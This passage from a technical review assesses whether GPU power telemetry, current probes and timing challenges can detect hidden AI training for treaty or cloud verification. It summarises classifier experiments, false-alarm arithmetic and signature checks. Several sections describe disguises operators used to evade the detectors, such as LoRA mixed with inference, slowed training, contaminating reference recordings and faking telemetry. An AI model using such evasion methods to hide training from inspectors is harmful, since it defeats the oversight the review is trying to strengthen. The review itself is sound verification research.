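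*Minos* (2026) uses much finer measurements, reading the power of AMD's MI300X accelerators every one or two milliseconds. It groups 18 graph-processing, scientific and machine learning programs by how often and how far their power exceeds the chip's rated limit. It can then match an unfamiliar program to known ones with similar spikes. This may be enough for managing a centre's power supply, but an inspector would still not know whether the unfamiliar program was training or a simulation with similar spikes.

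Network traffic may be a better signal than power for telling these kinds of computing apart. Halawa, Díaz Redondo and Fernández Vilas (2023) compared routine measurements from a supercomputing centre in Galicia, Spain, in *Unsupervised KPIs-Based Clustering of Jobs in HPC Data Centers*, and found that network traffic separated jobs into the clearest groups. This is consistent with the large differences in the data chips exchange during training, serving and grid simulation, but the groups do not necessarily correspond to those three kinds of work.

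### Training and serving in Microsoft's cloud

In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) compared training with inference to find out how many extra servers Microsoft could connect to the power supply of its existing data centres. They measured GPU power ten times a second on two servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, using one for training and the other for inference. They compared the results with the power draw of Microsoft's production clusters.

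During inference, each request began with a power spike in prefill that lasted less than a second, followed by a longer period of lower, steadier power in decode. During training, the chips worked in step, so their power rose and fell together.

This difference was also visible in whole clusters. In inference clusters, users send requests at different times, so spikes on different servers rarely coincide and the total power draw stays well below the maximum. In a large training run, thousands of chips peak together. The published version of the study, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), reports that inference clusters left about 21% of their power supply unused, compared with about 3% for training clusters. Both versions of the study found a gap, but its exact size is uncertain because the 2023 version put the training figure at about 10%. *Measurement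 of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites the published figures.

Patel and colleagues compared clusters devoted to one kind of work. They did not build a classifier, so their study has no classes, accuracy or confusions. A training job on a tenth of an inference cluster would change the total much less than training across the whole cluster would. Large simulations also produce coordinated peaks, because their chips work in step too.

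Their study also suggests that cloud companies may find it hard to check their customers' work. A customer who rents a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on the provider's hardware, controls the fast GPU readings inside it. The provider has to measure from outside, where readings are less frequent. They come every one to five seconds for a server, every two seconds for a row of racks, and every five seconds or more for a single GPU, so a prefill spike can easily fall between two readings.

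Public data from newer AI clusters has been of limited help. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes a Microsoft dataset with more than 44 million inference requests and a Shanghai AI Laboratory dataset with 880,000 jobs, including pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. Neither dataset includes detailed power data. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides GPU power traces, which should make it easier to test classifiers on current AI work. Such traces will need to cover many settings, because changing the batch size alone significantly altered training power in earlier tests on H100 servers cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*.

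### Honest records and ordinary variety

The high accuracy of some classifiers depends on information that only an honest user provides. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* analyses 1.5 million jobs run on one machine over nine months and predicts with 89% accuracy whether each will use a lot of power or a little. Its classifier reads users' job scripts, which name the software they intend to run. An operator who wanted to hide training would name other software in the script.

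Centres also vary in how much they automate the analysis of job data. In 2024, *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* found that many participating centres still searched this data by hand for jobs that needed attention. Fullop and Layman (2020), in *Generating HPC Job Profiles and Expectations with Time-Series Data*, describe a more automated approach at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory built profiles of its jobs from records of processor load, memory and bandwidth. So useful records may exist even at the most secret sites, although a government might well refuse to show them to foreign inspectors.

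The variety of ordinary work is another difficulty. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days on a university GPU cluster, during which 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemistry reserved 38% of the GPU time and computer science 5%. But chemists use both physical simulations and neural networks, so the department does not indicate the kind of work.

Inspectors might not need a recording of every program. Copos and Peisert cite earlier surveys in which 10 to 50 applications made up 60% to 80% of the work at many centres. But even if inspectors could recognise all of those applications perfectly, 20% to 40% of the work would remain unexplained. At a fully used site with 10,000 accelerators, 20% of a year's work is equivalent to 2,000 accelerators running all year.

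## Laboratory tests that separate training from other GPU work

The supercomputer studies looked at honest users, and most did not set out to find AI training. Two laboratory experiments from 2026 are closer to the problem an inspector would face. In both, researchers fitted a classifier to tell training from inference and other GPU work, then disguised training jobs to see how many it would miss. Unlike a signature check, this approach needs examples of the forbidden work.

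### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, the standard software for monitoring Nvidia GPUs, to record nine readings every second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host (the ordinary computer that controls the GPU). Recording them does not noticeably slow the job, and they contain no weights or training data.

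The collection covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre accelerator. Some of the servers had eight GPUs. Neural network training made up 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models, and the remaining 185 were neither.

To classify a run, the software cuts the recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats at regular intervals. A random forest, in this case a set of 400 decision trees, then sorts the windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features, and the forest combines the trees' results. A simpler method that adds up weighted features reached only 90% accuracy, which suggests that combinations of features matter more than any single feature.

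Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage version for practical use. The first forest classifies work as AI or non-AI. It uses every feature, including absolute levels, because memory use and power draw help to separate the two. The second forest handles only AI work and separates training from inference. It uses the shape and rhythm of the readings but not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because those levels differ between chips and between models, and an operator could try to match the level of some permitted job.

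A side experiment on an H100 confirmed that arithmetic intensity alone is not enough to identify training. Of 286 configurations of AI work other than training, 101 (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range for training.

The random forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly over the whole collection. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The test kept all windows from one run together, so the classifier could not score well by matching windows to others from the same run, as may have happened in the MIT test. But the collection contains repeated runs of the same jobs, and the classifier had been trained on examples of the disguises. A stricter test on ordinary work held out one job at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6%.

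The classifier also worked well on Nvidia chips it had not been fitted on. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. Accuracy was much lower when they fitted it on a single model, and often fell below 50% when that model was a consumer chip and the test chip was a data-centre one. An inspectorate would therefore want to fit the classifier on recordings from a variety of chips. Nobody knows yet how well the method works on chips from Google, AMD or Huawei, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test.

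### Disguises the classifier had not seen

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to fool the current classifier, then refitted it with examples of them. They ended up with 20 kinds of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a kind, it detected that kind every time. Real inspectors could not count on having examples, so the more useful test left out one kind and fitted the classifier on the others.

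| Kind of disguise | Detection when fitted only on ordinary work | Detection when fitted on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Altered levels of activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Reduced memory use, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
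| Disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Accuracy averaged 95.2% on unseen kinds of disguise, or 92.2% with the two kinds that relied on knowledge of the classifier included. Gargiulo and Kulp, who ran the second experiment, mistakenly give the 92.2% figure as 98.2%, which is the accuracy over the whole collection.

These averages give every kind of disguise equal weight, but an operator would look for the one that works best, so the lowest rates are more informative. They were 59% without knowledge of the classifier and 43% with it. The 43% case mixed low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that leaves most weights fixed, with a large amount of inference. This is very different from training a new model from scratch, but it could still matter under a ban that covers fine-tuning.

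Rahman and Tajdari call an operator with inside knowledge of the classifier a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the inspectorate and stealing it. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that under an agreement between states, the operator would not need to steal the classifier. Each side would insist on examining it, so the operator would receive it as a condition of the agreement. The essay suggests keeping only the timing of measurements and the choice of samples secret.

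The objection is convincing for a treaty, but less so for a cloud company, which can keep its classifier secret. It also makes the 43% detection rate look optimistic. In that test, the operator knew the previous version of the classifier, and the inspectors refitted it on related disguises before the final measurement. Against the version the operator knew, detection fell as low as 6%. If a treaty kept the current version open to both sides, the operator could always adapt its disguises to it.

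The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, because a large training run needs thousands of them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the distinctive traffic between chips during training. But none of their nine readings measures the fast direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have detected this traffic through its side effects. The four disguises in this group also came before the round with inside knowledge, and no test used more than a single server with eight GPUs.

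They also argue that the energy used by the backward pass gives the verifier a lasting advantage, since training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on them. But inspectors would not normally know how many tokens a site had processed, so they could not tell from energy use alone whether a GPU had trained on one million tokens or run inference on three million. The argument is much stronger if someone can verify how much inference the operator did.

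### A coil around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the probe's output 10 million times a second. The probe is a flexible coil that detects changes in the current through the magnetic field around the cable, without touching the wires. It cannot measure a steady current, so the classifier could not use the job's average power, which is among the most obvious clues in telemetry.

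The researchers recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three forms of training, reloading the model every time. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 other GPU states, including idle. In total, they made 930 five-second recordings.

Their classifier also uses two random forests. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from inference. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. On models that were not in its training data, it sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for labelling everything as training.

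The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The chip spends most of the update waiting for memory, so the electrical signal becomes much quieter than during the forward and backward passes. This dip occurs in every training step but not in inference, and its mix of frequencies differs from the rest of the signal.

Since most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, inspectors could use a slower recorder. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second. If each sample takes two bytes, a large site with 100,000 probes would produce 2 terabytes of data a second at the original rate and 7.6 gigabytes at the lower one.

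Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. The table gives detection rates as 95% intervals that reflect variation between models. For the first column of results, they fitted a classifier only on the 930 ordinary recordings. For the second, they added recordings of the three disguises not being tested. For the third, they added all four disguises but tested on a model the classifier had not seen.

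| Kind of training | Ordinary recordings only | Unseen disguise | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update rescheduled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Low-rank adaptation mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with a test for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

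The weak spot was again low-rank adaptation mixed with inference. The update took up so little of each recording that it barely affected features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the dip itself. It calculates

depth = 1 − (lowest signal strength, averaged over 20 milliseconds) / (median signal strength).

A recording without a dip scores close to 0. The disguised recordings typically scored about 0.68, meaning the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. The cut-off lay between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on how the classifier was fitted. A second condition, on the frequencies in the dip, excludes moments when the chip is idle. If a recording the classifier labelled as inference meets both conditions, the test relabels it as training.

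This test raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing where the classifier failed, so the result shows that inspectors can repair a known weakness, but is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has thought of. The test also raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points for the classifier in the middle column, measured on ordinary recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had not used to set the cut-off.

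They consider the probe substantially harder to evade than telemetry, and compare their 48–88% with the 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's worst case. The two disguises are similar in type, but only the telemetry disguise was designed with knowledge of the classifier. Finding out which instrument is harder to evade would require recording the same disguised jobs with both.

### One chip and a large run

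In the probe experiment, a single chip updated the whole model, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. Updates would be harder to detect in a large run. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on 64 accelerators, a step takes about 8 seconds and the update about 9 milliseconds. A five-second recording would miss the update more than a third of the time, and averaging over 20 milliseconds would blur any update it caught. Inspectors could record for longer to avoid missing the update. They might reduce the blurring by averaging over a shorter period, but this could cause more false alarms.

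A large run also has features that a single chip cannot show, such as shared pauses while the accelerators average their gradients. These pauses might be easier to see than the update, but simulations have them too. Nobody has yet published a probe recording of a frontier-scale run, so we can only guess whether training is easier or harder to identify at that scale.

### The price of disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp found that hiding the training cut the number of tokens trained per second by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, depending on the model and the disguise.

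Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 90 days on 60,000 H100s. If the measured losses applied to that run, it would take 125 days with a 28% loss of speed and 293 days with a 69% loss. To finish in 90 days, the operator would need about 83,000 H100s in the first case and 195,000 in the second. Even the smaller loss means 39% more chip-time, about twice the extra cost that Scher and Thiergart thought a determined operator could afford. This calculation is rough because the measurements come from fine-tuning on one chip.

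Rahman and Tajdari think such costs make disguise uneconomic at the frontier, which may be true of a company racing its competitors. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* points out that an actor without economic motives can pay and wait. A state might accept a delay of several months if its rivals had really stopped, since it would still end up with the only new model. But a longer run gives inspectors more time to find it, and every extra accelerator has to be declared or hidden.

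### Whose instrument is it?

Telemetry is the cheaper of the two because Nvidia GPUs already produce it, so a site would need no new sensors, and one sample a second is easy to store. But the operator's own software reports the readings, and it could substitute false ones or readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this cannot happen, so their 98.2% result applies only to truthful readings.

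Rahman is addressing this problem in his next project, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. According to its page on the research-funding site Manifund, weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in the operating system could let an operator fake the telemetry. Rahman plans to monitor six consumer GPUs with a Rogowski coil, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. The budget lists the coil at $150, far less than the price of a data-centre accelerator, so the cost of the sensors may not be the main obstacle to outside measurement.

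Physical access is probably an obstacle to using this method. The verifier owns the probe, and the operator's software cannot alter what it measures, but somebody has to install the probe next to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would also need tamper protection and probably a continuous presence on site. The H200 they used is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many large AI servers use accelerators mounted directly on a board, with no separate cable to clamp, so inspectors would have to find another measuring point or have the manufacturer build one in.

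A probe could also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used a chip's physical signals to recover a neural network's design or even its weights. Governments and companies that would accept a once-a-second temperature reading may refuse an instrument that takes 10 million samples a second. The result at 38,000 samples a second suggests a possible compromise, although nobody has shown how much a hostile inspector could learn at that rate.

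The two kinds of measurement are also useful together. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those from a plug at the wall. In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the wall reading was about 68 to 80 watts higher. With four kinds of disguise, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise made the CPU work hard, which GPU telemetry does not show. An unexplained difference would help inspectors decide where to look, but it would not prove cheating, since a legitimate program can also use the CPU heavily.

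### Questions put to the chip

A verifier that trusts neither the telemetry nor the host can also give the GPU a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four such tasks. One is a puzzle that the chip can solve only by trying many possibilities, using a lot of memory. Another is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A third is a set of large matrix multiplications, which use the same units of the chip as AI does. The answers take longer if the chip is busy with other work.

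When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPU as the tests, larger models caused longer delays in the memory-heavy and matrix tests. However, the tests have to run almost continuously, which uses power and slows down even an honest operator's jobs.

The fourth task checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a calculation that needs those data. The GPU can answer quickly only if the data are still in its own memory. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. Running a language model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out and produced a visible delay.

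This uses little power, but it takes up 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. An operator could hardly accept that on a chip meant to serve a large model. The test seems more useful for chips declared idle, where the memory is free and any substantial AI job would be a violation. The additional check that Monfared and colleagues propose identifies the model of GPU but not the individual device, so it leaves open which chip gave the answer.

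None of the four tests distinguishes training from inference. Training and inference both keep the arithmetic units busy and fill the memory, and Monfared and colleagues measured delays only with running language models. They set no cut-offs, calculated no error rates, and describe the results as indications of use, not proof. The tests would mainly help inspectors establish whether a chip is busy, which is more relevant to limiting the amount of hidden computing than to identifying its kind.

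### No weather model and no busy chatbot

Neither of the two classifier experiments included a real weather, climate or particle transport code. Rahman and Tajdari made 65 scientific computing runs. The examples they name are fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulations, which calculate the pull that many objects exert on one another. The other non-AI runs mined cryptocurrency, rendered images, processed video, left the GPU idle or did miscellaneous jobs.

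Gargiulo and Kulp used short programs that each repeat a single operation, such as Fourier transforms, matrix multiplication in several number formats, sorting, random-number generation, copying data, or multiplying a vector by a sparse matrix (one that consists mostly of zeros). Some of these operations are common in simulation, but a real weather model or weapons code combines many of them and also has quiet phases. Tests on the short programs do not show whether a classifier would mistake those phases for an optimiser update.

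The published error rates also don't show how often the classifier mistakes scientific work for training. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% covers inference and all the other permitted jobs together. They made 537 runs without training, 65 of them scientific, and 3.06% of 537 is about 16. If every run counted equally and all the errors fell on scientific runs, the classifier would have mistaken a quarter of those runs for training at the same overall rate. There is no reason to think the errors were so concentrated, but the overall rate does not rule it out.

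The recordings of AI inference have a similar gap. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test services with many simultaneous users. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill, the reading of the prompt, and ran it in a continuous loop. This made their test harder in one respect, because prefill uses the chip much as the main passes of training do. But a real chatbot spends much of its time on decode, which leaves the chip waiting for memory, as the optimiser update does. The chip also sits idle when no requests arrive. A detector that looks for quiet moments might therefore raise many more false alarms on a busy chatbot than in the laboratory.

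### Three thousand flags every half minute

Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs, all doing permitted work. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, inspectors would get about 3,060 flags in every 30-second window, or nearly 9 million a day.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 989 of them in an average window. It would also flag about 3,030 GPUs doing other work, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was right 97% of the time when it labeled work as training, but more than 60% of the runs in their collection were training, and flags are much less reliable where training is rare.

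At this scale, inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If errors were independent, an innocent GPU would be flagged in about 4 of them, and a GPU running the hardest disguise, which has a 43% detection rate, would be flagged in about 51. Inspectors could then set the threshold at 25 flags an hour and would almost never accuse an innocent GPU or miss a disguised one.

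But errors are unlikely to be independent. If 3% of innocent jobs look suspicious all the time, the same 3,060 GPUs will still be on the list after a month. Likewise, the 43% could be an average of some versions of the disguise the classifier nearly always catches and others it nearly always misses.

One result from the telemetry experiment suggests that the classifier's errors tend to persist. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy rose only from about 98.2% with 5-second windows to at most 99.0% with windows of up to two minutes. If most errors came from momentary noise, the longer windows should have removed more of them. This evidence is indirect, because longer windows also change the features that the classifier uses.

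Chips running the same job can also produce the same error. If a weather model on 20,000 GPUs happens to look like training, most of them will probably trigger false alarms together, and their agreement will add almost nothing to the evidence. Inspectors would need to count jobs instead of GPUs, which would require trustworthy information about which chips were working together. They would also need to know how often each kind of program causes a lasting false alarm, and measuring that would take many long recordings of real scientific codes and busy chatbots.

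## A laboratory test that checks work against its declaration

A signature check does not need examples of training. In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of such a check with a sensor outside the chip. The test recorded a chip for hours at a time, so unlike separate five-second recordings, it gives some idea of how often inspectors would face an alarm.

### Sixty-two runs on one chip

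Kimpson clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done, and sampled it about 200,000 times a second. In this test the operator controls the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights, about 400 times fewer than the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples.

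The declaration covered the chip's decode, prefill and idle states. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training, non-AI work such as large matrix multiplications, and training hidden by five kinds of disguise. In two of these, the chip alternated between training and the declared inference or ran both at once. The other three changed the timing or power use of the training.

### From five seconds of current to an alarm

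The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each. The features describe the signal's frequencies and how its strength varies between successive stretches of a few milliseconds, but not its overall strength.

A method called an isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is. Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of declared work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of these windows and keeps dividing it. At each division, the tree picks a feature and a value at random and separates the windows above that value from those below. A window that resembles many others stays in their company for many divisions, while an odd one is soon alone. To score a new window, the software sends it through the same divisions and calculates

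score = 2<sup>−(average number of divisions / expected number)</sup>.

With the settings in this test, the expected number of divisions is about 10. A window that takes 10 divisions scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores about 0.71.

The cut-off comes from separate recordings of declared work, 170 windows of decode and 170 of idle. Kimpson set it at 0.629, the score that 5% of these windows exceeded. Nearly all of that 5% was idle, so the cut-off was looser for decode than for idle. On the day set aside for testing, the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

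The monitor scores a new window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of signal. It starts an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the cut-off, and ends it after five in a row do not.

### 188 hidden episodes and half an hour of decode

The check flagged every window in which training ran at the same time as inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. These figures come mostly from recordings that Kimpson had while developing the method.

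The test day provides cleaner evidence. It contained 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, between stretches of declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor still found all 188 episodes, with only a few false alarms, when the cut-offs were set so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of the declared windows exceeded them, and with alarm rules from two windows in three to five in five.

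With the standard settings, the test raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent the other 28.5 minutes on decode and never ran prefill. That is too little time to show that false alarms are rare on a busy chip, because even at a rate of 6.3 an hour, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. At a site with 10,000 busy accelerators, that rate would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour.

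The true rate may be far lower, and it would not be hard to find out. To be 95% sure that each chip raises less than one false alarm a year, inspectors would need about three chip-years of honestly declared work without an alarm. A thousand chips could supply this in a little over a day if their errors were independent. Even one false alarm per chip a year would still mean up to 27 a day at the whole site.

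The margin between permitted and forbidden work is more worrying. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training (hidden or not) and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high. But the hardest run to detect, which trained and served at the same time, had windows scoring as low as 0.658, only 0.029 above the cut-off. When Kimpson recalculated the cut-off from random resamples of the same recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. At the highest cut-off, the gap shrinks to 0.017.

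None of the disguises was designed to exploit that gap, because Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Kimpson also left out low-rank adaptation diluted with inference, the disguise on which both earlier classifiers did worst, so comparing the 99.9% with those results does not show that the signature check is better. A classifier that Kimpson fitted to examples of training on the same chip did nearly as well as the signature check.

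The equipment also adds some uncertainty, because the recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, and these show up in the recording as false lower ones. This hardly matters during training, but on an idle chip, where the current is small, the false signal may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Idle recordings helped to fit the forest and largely determined the cut-off, so another recorder might give a different cut-off.

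### Loud and silent failure

Kimpson repeated the test with parts of the declared work missing from the reference recordings. The outcome depended on where the gaps were.

| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the cut-off | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 episodes began during an alarm | Almost constant alarm while idle |
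| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the inspectors recorded only decode. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong and add the missing recording.

In the third row, they built the forest from decode alone but included idle when setting the cut-off. Idle looks very different from decode, so it scored high and pushed the cut-off up to 0.786, above the score of every window in which training ran alongside inference. The monitor then misses hidden training, and the failure is silent because a good monitor would also raise no alarm during declared work. Prefill, which was also missing from the forest, no longer raised an alarm either. Inspectors could avoid this particular mistake by setting the cut-off only with kinds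 of work that the forest includes.

The test also fails silently if the reference recordings contain training, which a dishonest operator might slip in. The cut-off is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so it can shift if only about 5% of them are training. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows of declared work, detection of the hardest run fell from 100% to zero.

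If the windows used to build the forest include training, the check treats similar training as normal. When training made up 7% of those windows, the check flagged none of a separate run that fine-tuned all the model's weights, although it still flagged all of a run that used low-rank adaptation. Detection of the hardest disguised run was less sensitive to this contamination and fell to zero only when training made up about 60% of the windows.

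### Recordings with a witness

With a signature check, inspectors therefore do much of their work on the day of the recording. Kimpson concludes that inspectors need recordings made while the operator cannot train AI models. Inspectors who check nuclear warheads against a template face a similar problem, because they first have to establish that the template is genuine.

It is not obvious how to meet that condition. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed the signature check, thought inspectors might struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had read, and left open how much access inspectors would need. They suggested that inspectors with such access could live at the site for a time, with limited contact with their own government. Some of the secrets they saw might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

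One visit would not be enough to record a reference. A small reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged 5 of 850 windows over five decode runs in four sessions, always the first window of a run. All these recordings were made within five days, so they cannot show whether a signature lasts for months.

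Inspectors also need to test the finished monitor. Kimpson recommends holding back some recordings of every declared workload to see whether they cause alarms. Passing this test does not prove that the monitor works, so inspectors should also run a workload they know to be training. In a test like this, the silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17% of the windows, and the good one flagged 100%.

Undisguised training is an easy test. After Kimpson contaminated the cut-off with 18 windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but completely missed the hardest disguise. Inspectors would need test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as a cheat's would. They can build the check without examples of forbidden work, but they need such examples to test it, and they can only test disguises they have thought of.

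### One recording for many chips

Kimpson monitored the same chip that had supplied the reference recording. A site with 10,000 accelerators would need either a recording from each of them or evidence that one chip's recording can serve as the reference for another. Baker and colleagues suggested recording declared work on the verifier's own hardware. This would stop the operator from tampering with the recording, but it would work only if a signature recorded on one chip is valid for others.

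Chips of the same model differ in performance. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) studied this variation using more than 18,800 hours of measurements from five large computing centres. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), the variation was greater in programs that do more arithmetic, because of how the chips manage power, but each GPU's behaviour stays consistent over time. The differences can be distinctive enough to identify a chip. In a small test, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) matched GPUs to their earlier fingerprints with 98.8% accuracy, or 100% when each check could use the better of two attempts.

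None of this work measured whether the differences would disrupt a signature check, and features that ignore the overall strength of the current may be less sensitive to them. But the gap between the cut-off and the hardest disguise was small even on one chip. If every chip needs its own reference, making the recordings used here would take about 85 minutes per chip. All the chips could run at the same time, so the larger burden would be witnessing what 10,000 chips were running.

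Reference recordings of GPU work have also proved fragile in computer security. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares programs with trusted recordings to detect tampering by hackers. The researchers warn that different inputs, and competition for the chip's resources, can alter or stretch a recording and cause false alarms. They therefore divide a program into segments, check each one separately, and have the program emit a marker where each segment begins. Under controlled conditions, this method detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarm rates as low as zero. It might suit a weather model, which has distinct phases, but it depends on trusting the program's owner and the chip's own counters. A treaty verifier could trust neither, and an operator who wanted to cheat could emit false markers.

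### What an alarm means at a scientific site

An alarm from a signature check means that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. When the H200 ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This work scored in the same range as training, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. The monitor also flagged a run that trained nothing because it discarded every update it calculated. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions before any accusation. Looking for training directly would not remove the ambiguity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a detector that searches for training's repeating cycle, and other work with a similar cycle also sets it off.

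The check flagged all prefill when the reference lacked it, even though prefill used the same model on the same chip as decode. It would probably also flag a weather model that the reference lacked. If this result carries over to weather centres and physics laboratories, they would need a separate witnessed recording for every simulation program on the site. This is an inference from one chip that never ran a full scientific code.

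One recording per program might not be enough. A short recording of a weather model could miss the occasional radiation phase, and the monitor might then raise an alarm each time that phase ran. A new version of the code might also change the power signature, as a different number of parallel processes did for Köhler and colleagues.

How much this matters depends on the site. A national weather service runs a few large programs on a timetable, so inspectors could record a complete forecast and return after each major upgrade. A research centre is much harder to inspect because its users rewrite their programs whenever they like. Inspectors could not witness every new job on a busy university cluster like the one in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*.

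If inspectors recorded only the most common programs and tolerated alarms from the rest, a large share of the work at many centres would have no reference, judging by the surveys that Copos and Peisert cite. The monitor would be in alarm through much of that work, and training during those alarms would not raise a new one, as happened with most of the episodes when the reference held only decode. Alarms caused by missing references are therefore safe only if inspectors can correct them.

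Recording more programs also widens the range of signals that count as normal, and the margin was already thin with three kinds of work. Kimpson did not test how the check performs as the declaration grows. The difficulty is greatest at a site that legitimately trains a neural network to forecast the weather, because its reference would have to include training. On the H200, a 7% share of training was enough to make another full fine-tuning run pass as declared work. A weather network may look different enough from a language model to avoid this, but nobody has tested it. Until someone does, it would be safer to confine permitted training to separate machines with their own reference, so that the reference for the other machines contains no training.

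## What theory and simulation say power measurements can rule out

The probes in the laboratory tests have to sit beside each chip. A meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building would be easier to install and protect, but it would record only the combined power of everything the cable supplies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have studied what a verifier could conclude from such a meter about the amount and kind of computing. They had no power records from a real data centre. They studied the amount by combining a derivation with measurements on single chips, and the kind by simulating the power use of a whole building.

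### Cheap and expensive operations

Every arithmetic operation uses energy, so the total energy limits how much computing took place. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues approximate it as

r = κ × α × C × V<sup>2</sup>.

The factor κ depends on the number format, since multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. α is the share of the circuits that switch on or off, which depends on the data; multiplying zeros over and over switches very few. C is larger when data travel further between memory and the arithmetic units. V is the supply voltage, which the chip raises and lowers along with its clock speed.

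The operator controls all four factors, and a power meter does not measure them separately. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore use as much energy as many low-energy ones.

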